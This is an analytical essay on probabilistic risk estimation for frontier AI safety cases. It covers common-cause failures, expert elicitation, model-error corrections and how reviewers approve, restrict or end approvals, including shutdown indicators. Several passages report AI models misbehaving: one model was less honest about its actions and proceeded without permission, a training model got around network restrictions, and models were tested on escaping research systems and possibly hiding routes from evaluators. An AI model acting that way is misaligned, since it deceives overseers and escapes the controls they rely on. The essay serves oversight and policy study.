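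A Bayesian network can represent such links in a diagram where each node stands for an event or quantity, and arrows run from causes to the things they affect. Experts give the probability of each node for every combination of its causes. A common cause becomes a node with arrows to everything it affects.

For example, suppose an attack has four steps, and an AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking. With a strong model, the attacker has a 0.5 chance of completing each step, and with a weak one, 0.1. The average chance for each step is 0.3. An analyst who treated the steps as independent would calculate 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 for the whole attack. With the common cause in the network, the probability is

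0.5 × 0.5⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.031,

nearly four times as high. Jackson and colleagues think links of this kind are likely, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. They report that most current risk models nevertheless assume independent inputs, which they say is "rarely justified".

The analyst can also use the network to update the estimates. If an attacker completes the first step, the probability that the model is strong rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance of completing the next step rises from 30% to 43%.

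However, experts must supply many more numbers. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. An analyst who uses correlations has a similar problem, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show defenders responding to attackers who then change their methods.

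Murray and colleagues reduce the number of estimates needed by using simple rules for combining steps. If a criminal can enter a network by deceiving an employee, with probability 0.3, or by exploiting a software flaw, with probability 0.2, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Analysts often add a "leak" term for the probability of success by a route the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every route. This underestimates the criminal's chance of success and so makes the system look safer than it is.

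More detail does not always make the model more accurate. Experts may find a small step easier to estimate than a whole attack, but a detailed model includes only the routes its builders thought of, while an expert who judges the whole attack can allow for others. Experts may also imagine different versions of the same step, so that their combined estimates describe an attack that none of them had in mind. Several participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that present data justify very detailed models.

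### Why the median can understate the risk

The true figure is equally likely to be above or below the median. Multiplying medians can give a result far below the average risk.

Suppose a risk is the product of three independent probabilities. Experts put the median of each at one in 100, with a 90% range from one in 1,000 to one in 10. The analyst gives each probability a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying the medians gives a risk of one in a million.

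For a lognormal distribution, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The upper end of a 90% range is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

σ = ln 10/1.645 = 1.40.

The mean of each factor is then e^(1.40²/2), or about 2.66, times its median. The means of independent factors multiply, so the mean of the product is about 2.66³, or 19, times its median, which is 19 in a million.

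A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so a few draws give probabilities above 1. Capping these at 1 reduces the mean only slightly here, to about 18 in a million. Capping has a larger effect when the medians are higher. If each were one in 10, it would reduce the ratio of mean to median from 19 to about nine.

The mean is the right figure for the probability that harm occurs. If there is a 10% chance that a risk is one in 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero, the probability of harm is one in 10,000. The median risk is zero, which leaves out the higher value that accounts for all of the danger.

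The analyst should report both the mean risk and the confidence that the risk is within the limit, because a decision-maker cannot infer that confidence from the mean alone. In the lognormal example, suppose the claim is that the risk is at most ten in a million. About 83% of the draws are below that limit, so the analyst has about 83% confidence in the claim. Yet the mean is nearly twice the limit, because the risk in some of the other draws is far above it.

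Dependence between the factors makes the gap between the mean and the median much larger. If the logarithms of the three factors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the mean of the product is more than 350 times the median, before capping. The simulation also needs many draws, because a few very large ones largely determine the mean. With independent factors, the standard error is about 60% of the mean after 1,000 draws and about 6% after 100,000.

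### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than the risk itself. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of a 1% risk claimed with 95% confidence.

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it is. The overall probability is

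0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the chance that the model is wrong. A more favourable calculation would hardly help, because even a calculated risk of one in a billion would leave the total at about ten in a million. For a calculated risk of one in 100, on the other hand, this correction would make almost no difference.

The table shows the total risk, in chances per million, when the calculated risk is one in a million:

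| Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if wrong: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1% | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 10% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

The best source for a figure such as 1% would be a record of how often similar models had turned out to be seriously wrong. By the 3/n limit, the analyst would need about 300 such models with no serious error to put the 95% upper limit at 1%. AI risk models have no such record. Jackson and colleagues explain that the catastrophes these models describe have not happened, so nobody can compare the predictions with the outcomes.

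Analysts can also plant errors and see whether reviewers find them. Murray and colleagues changed three of the 12 probabilities in one of their cyber models, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but with only three errors planted, the 95% upper limit on the share of errors such a reviewer would miss is 63%. Noticing a wrong number may also be easier than noticing a missing step, which the experiment did not test.

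Analysts can also compare independent models. If two teams' estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong by a factor of ten or more. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models for this reason, and think agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence. Weather forecasters also weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather. Analysts cannot do this for AI catastrophes. Models that rely on the same experts or benchmarks may also agree because they contain the same mistake.

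The 1% will therefore usually be a judgement, and so will the risk if the model is wrong. An analyst could base the second figure on a rough estimate that does not depend on the model, such as the historical rate of comparable disasters. Working backwards from the limit is often more useful. If the permitted risk is five in a million and the other figures stay the same, the chance that the model is wrong must be below about 0.4%. A reviewer who cannot believe the chance is that low for a new kind of model should not accept the claim. If the experts already widened their ranges to allow for mistakes in the model, adding a separate correction would count the same doubt twice.

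### Finding the estimate that decides the result

The analyst can run a sensitivity analysis to see which estimate most affects the overall probability, varying one input at a time and keeping the others at their best estimates. The table shows the results for the three safeguards, using invented ranges. Each safeguard's individual failure rate applies when the common cause is absent.

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Probability that all three safeguards fail |
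|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting fails | 10% | 5% to 20% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Filter fails | 5% | 2% to 10% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Monitoring fails | 20% | 10% to 40% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Common cause occurs | 2% | 0.1% to 4% | 0.2% to 4.1% |

Suppose the safety claim permits all three to fail in at most 1% of attacks. Only the estimate for the common cause can move the result across this limit, so testing the filter thousands more times would not settle whether the claim is true. With the other inputs at their best estimates, the claim is true if the common cause occurs in less than about 0.9% of attacks.

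A sensitivity analysis cannot reveal an input that the model leaves out. If the analyst had assumed that the safeguards were independent, the table would have had only three rows. Even with all three inputs at their worst values, the result would have been 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8%, which comfortably meets the claim. Before varying the numbers, the analyst therefore has to ask what could link the safeguards.

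Varying one input at a time can also hide how an input's effect depends on the others. Monitoring seems unimportant in the table because the common cause accounts for most of the risk. If the common cause occurred in only 0.1% of attacks, raising monitoring's failure rate from 10% to 40% would double the total, from 0.15% to 0.30%. Analysts can vary all the inputs together, or use Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. A stable order shows that the model is consistent, though it could still be wrong.

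When one elicited number decides the result, the analyst should say so next to the result. A report on the three safeguards might read:

Tests put the failure rates for vetting, the filter and monitoring at 10%, 5% and 20%. With these rates, the claim that all three fail in at most 1% of attacks holds only if a common cause disables them all in less than about 0.9% of attacks. No test has included such a cause. Five outside experts estimated its rate at between 0.1% and 4%, with an average of 2%, and two of the five estimates were below 0.9%. The evidence does not support the claim.

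This wording separates what the developer measured from what the experts judged, and it lets a reader who disagrees with the experts see whether a different estimate would change the conclusion. A reader told only that the failure probability is 2.1% could not tell either of these things.

A favourable result needs the same care. If the experts' average had been 0.5%, the calculated total would have been about 0.6%, and the claim would have appeared to hold. But if they thought there was only a 70% chance that the common cause was below 0.9%, confidence in the claim would be about 70%, even if the developer knew the other failure rates exactly. To raise that confidence, the developer would need evidence about the common cause, for instance from an exercise in which mock attackers use a stolen customer account to try a new technique against all three safeguards at once.

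## Deciding on the result and revising it after deployment

Once analysts have an overall probability, someone has to decide whether to release the system. At WIPP, DOE writes the assessment and EPA decides. AI developers usually do both. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The managers who decide on a release are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. Concern for revenue can influence the decision less if the company sets its review procedure before anyone knows the result.

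### How a reviewer reaches a decision

The reviewer first checks that the claim matches the decision, as EPA did when it rejected an assessment of 19 panels for a decision about 12. Claims about AI models can become outdated within weeks. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers the models the company had on 15 July. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November and agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's agreement did not cover the newer models Anthropic had released by then, including Claude Opus 5.5.

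The reviewer then assigns people to argue against the case. They need to see the same evidence as the people who wrote it and should gain nothing from its approval. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) used an internal Stress-Testing Team and METR. Both could read the passages Anthropic withheld from the public and comment on whether it was right to withhold them.

A reviewer can reject the argument in a safety case and still accept its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. But METR relied on later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It thought Anthropic's survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer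 as a "no". Reviewers should record both judgments, because a developer that reuses a weak argument for a stronger model may reach a false conclusion.

Anthropic also asked a Claude model to review its August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and spent 24 minutes looking for omissions and misleading statements. This is a quick way to find inconsistencies, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Claude models can be trusted, for the same reason that simulated experts are poor judges of their own honesty.

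The next step is to test whether plausible changes in the elicited values would reverse the decision. Suppose one part of the seven-day safety case claims that executives' failure to shut the model down has at most a 1% chance per year of leading to more than $1 billion of damage. Experts put the annual chance of detecting an attack that only a prompt shutdown would keep below $1 billion at 4%. They put the chance that executives would order the shutdown in time at 80%. The risk is then

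0.04 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.008,

or 0.8%, which is within the limit. The result reverses if the chance of such an attack is above 5% or the chance of a prompt order is below 75%. If the experts' ranges were 2% to 8% for the attack and 50% to 95% for the order, both turning points would be well inside them. At the unfavourable ends, the risk is 0.08 × 0.50, or 4%. The reviewer should also leave out each expert in turn and try another method of averaging.

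A reviewer can **approve** the release if the claim holds across the plausible values. It does not in this example, but the reviewer could **restrict** the release to a setting where it does. For instance, the developer could admit only vetted customers and install an automatic shutdown that takes the model offline 12 hours after an alert unless two executives and an outside reviewer sign an order to keep it running. Suppose the experts estimate that, under these restrictions, the chance of an attack is 1% to 4% and the chance of a timely shutdown is 75% to 98%. The worst combination is a 4% chance of an attack and a 25% chance that the shutdown is not timely. This gives 0.04 × 0.25, which is exactly 1%, so the claim holds. The experts have to make new estimates because the developer might otherwise assume that its restrictions work.

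**Delay** makes sense when the developer can collect evidence that might change the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Waiting is less useful for learning what executives would do in a crisis, because an uneventful month provides almost no evidence.

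If neither restrictions nor further tests would make the claim credible, the reviewer should **refuse**. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had measured these faults, which would also have annoyed customers. A company would find it harder to cancel a popular product if its only reason were five experts' concern about an attack that had never happened.

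### Ranking safeguards and certifying a limit

An estimate can be too rough to show that a risk is below a limit and still help a developer choose between safeguards. Suppose the annual risk from a model could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Vetting customers would halve the risk, and a new filter would cut it by a fifth. Vetting is the better choice whatever the starting risk, because both reductions are proportional to it. But the risk after vetting could still be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, so the developer cannot claim that it is below a limit of 1%.

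The ranking can still be wrong if the estimates of each safeguard's effect are poor. For example, if most attackers would use stolen customer accounts, vetting might do little and the filter would be better. The reviewer therefore has to check the relative effects, which the developer can often test even when it can't measure the starting risk.

Jackson and colleagues find that most research on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, which makes it hard to decide which safeguards to add first or to weigh one risk against another. Rough numbers help with both tasks, and with finding the weakest assumption in a safety case. The developer should state each number's purpose next to it. Otherwise someone may later take a figure meant for comparing two filters and cite it as proof that the product is safe.

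### Should such probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say these estimates do not come from a validated model or method, and that people tend to trust a number more than a description in words even when the number is a guess.

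Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. They consider human extinction by AI too unlike any past event for this method to work. The Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species, which forecasters have used as comparisons, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

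A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. This helps with asteroid strikes, which are purely physical events, but nobody has such a theory for AI, so forecasters are left with subjective judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restrictions on releasing open models, which would burden people and companies who stand to benefit from those models.

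Their objection is narrow. They think numerical forecasts are generally good, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts developments in AI. They also accept that estimates of existential risk may help companies with their own decisions. Estimates of how long a developer takes to detect intruders differ from estimates of existential risk because investigators have records of past intrusions and the developer can stage mock attacks. Splitting a claim into parts like this one therefore answers some of the objection.

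But part of the objection remains, because if four factors in a calculation come from good records and a fifth is a guess, the product is still partly a guess. In the seven-day claim, the guess is whether executives would act, and the claim also covers attacks that by definition have no precedent. The political argument applies again when a regulator relies on a developer's safety case, because a private company's estimate then becomes a reason for public policy. A regulator can partly answer it by setting disputed values in a published rule, as EPA did for mining near WIPP. People can then challenge the rule without having to accept an expert's private judgement.

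A common reply is that decisions made without numbers still involve judgements of likelihood. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 million a year and prevent a possible loss of $10 billion. If the government weighs only these sums, it should adopt the restriction when the annual chance of the loss is above 1%. A minister who rejects the restriction because the danger is "speculative" is acting as though the chance is below 1%. Stating this threshold lets others question that judgement.

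This is a good argument for stating the probability at which a decision would change, but it does not show that anyone can estimate the actual probability. If the decision would change at 1% and defensible estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, the government has to decide on other grounds, such as whether it could reverse a mistake and who would suffer the loss. Estimates of extinction risk vary at least this widely, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection largely stands there. For cyberattacks and other harms with frequent, observable steps, estimates can at least narrow the dispute.

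### Deciding in advance what ends an approval

An approval rests on assumptions that may later become false. In other industries, companies usually write a safety case before a system enters service and seldom revise it, partly because revision by hand is slow and costly. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system that connects the claims in a safety case to current data about the AI system. It uses safety performance indicators, an idea from self-driving cars. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a particular claim still holds. Cârlan and colleagues tried the approach on a safety case about cyberattacks.

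To use this approach, a developer links each important assumption to something it can observe and chooses in advance the value at which approval would end. Choosing later is risky because by then customers depend on the system and the developer has a reason to explain away bad results.

Chance variation makes the threshold hard to choose. Suppose the developer stages ten mock attacks a month. Monitoring normally catches 90% of them within a day, and the developer needs to know if that rate falls to 60%.

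| Approval ends after | Chance of ending in a month when monitoring still catches 90% | Chance of ending in a month when monitoring catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more misses | 26% | 95% |
| 3 or more misses | 7% | 83% |

The stricter rule would interrupt a sound service about once every four months, and staff might start to ignore it. The looser rule would do so about once every 14 months, but it has a 17% chance of missing the fall in any one month. More mock attacks would reduce both kinds of error.

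Some assumptions fail because nobody checks them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic took eleven months to discover a gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, 133 million contractors' chats ran without these classifiers. A simple indicator, such as the daily share of chats screened, might have revealed the gap within days.

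A threshold also has to be clear enough for outsiders to tell when a system has crossed it. METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had revised its threshold for that capability since its previous report. Such a change may be justified, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the developer can move it as its models get close. An outside reviewer could keep the original wording and decide whether to approve any change.

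The approval should also end after a set period or amount of use, even if every indicator looks good. The bounds from operating experience can help set that amount. Changes to the model should end the approval sooner. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that, under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. The company must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if connecting it to other software increases the risk. Since OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month, a review every six months could miss several models.

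It can be hard to decide how much a model must change before it needs a new safety case. OpenAI has proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, and would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at hacking without crossing such a threshold.

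### The shutdown claim after release

In the restricted release described earlier, the experts put the chance of a timely shutdown at 75% to 98%. Suppose their best estimate is 90%. The reviewer approves the release for three months or five million uses, whichever comes first, and sets these conditions:

| Assumption | What the developer observes | What ends the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can withdraw the model quickly | Time taken in unannounced monthly drills | A drill that takes more than four hours |
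| The automatic shutdown works | Monthly tests on a copy of the service | Any failure |
| Executives will not block a shutdown | Their decisions after smaller alerts | One improper override |
| The experts' estimate still applies | Share of the company's revenue that comes from the model, 10% at the time of the estimate | A share above 20% |
| Nobody else can run the model | Security investigations | Evidence that someone has copied the weights |

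Nobody can observe executives' future willingness to shut down the model, so revenue is a useful, though indirect, indicator. The experts judged what executives would do if a shutdown would cost them a tenth of their revenue. If that cost doubles, the experts need to answer again.

Suppose an alert occurs in the second month and the executives keep the model running without the outside reviewer's signature. If the reviewer treats the experts' 90% as equivalent to ten past decisions, nine of them prompt, the new estimate is 9/11, or 82%. A second refusal would lower it to 9/12, exactly the 75% that the claim needs, and a third refusal would take it below that.

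The reviewer still has good reason to end the approval the first time executives refuse to shut the model down. The formula doesn't distinguish a decision about a small alert from one about a billion-dollar crisis. Executives who refuse a cheap shutdown will probably refuse an expensive one, but five prompt shutdowns after minor alerts provide little evidence of what they would do after a major alert. After a refusal, the developer should take the model offline or move customers to an older model until the reviewer has approved a new case. If a refusal led only to a meeting, the same executives could decide to keep the model running.

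OpenAI has built some of what such a scheme needs. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "control room" that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. If a product had a similar switch, people would have almost all of the one-day allowance to decide. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also requires staff to pause a model's activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false.

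There is also some evidence that OpenAI's managers will accept a costly stop. After a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September 2026, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The halt is more informative than a drill, but customers could still use the company's released products. Withdrawing one of those products would cost more and anger people outside the company.

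### Developers' practice up to December 2026

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

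The guidelines include some conditions that stop work automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposed alert system that pauses a training run and contacts a staff member. Developers would also track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. These measures bring the evidence closer to what Feakins and colleagues wanted, since they cover decisions long before release. However, the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover use by staff and customers.

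OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By then it also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release to customers. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own good behaviour once staff and customers give the model wider access. It also has its strongest models continually try to escape from the research systems. This tests the isolation directly, although a model that recognised the test might not reveal every escape route it had found.

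OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months testing claims such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use". Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

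Anthropic's August Risk Report breaks the risk from misaligned models into parts, but rates them in words rather than numbers. For example, it concludes that unknown severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims have the weaker ratings "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger conclusion if they are independent, but they would justify much less if one mistake undermined them all, such as overlooking a model's ability to hide its behaviour from evaluators. Without numbers, a reader cannot check how much the conclusion depends on the claims being independent.

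Verbal ratings also combine risk with confidence. Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", yet wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The Next Web explains that the company made the change because it was less certain, not because of new evidence. Separate numbers for the risk and for confidence in the claim would have made this clear, but Anthropic may not be able to justify such numbers.

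Anthropic's policy calls for a new Risk Report every three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company aims to seek public outside review of these reports but does not commit to it, and that Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

The European Union's code of practice calls for risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to harm, and risk estimation, which judges how likely and how severe that harm would be. It leaves the choice of methods open. Jackson and colleagues find that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also leaves the methods for its risk assessments undefined. Two developers could therefore assess the same risk by different methods and give a regulator results that it could not compare.

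SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach will produce evidence for later rules, but that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. EPA could rerun DOE's model with its own drilling rate and solubility values, but a state agency can't do this kind of check if it receives only a rating of "low".
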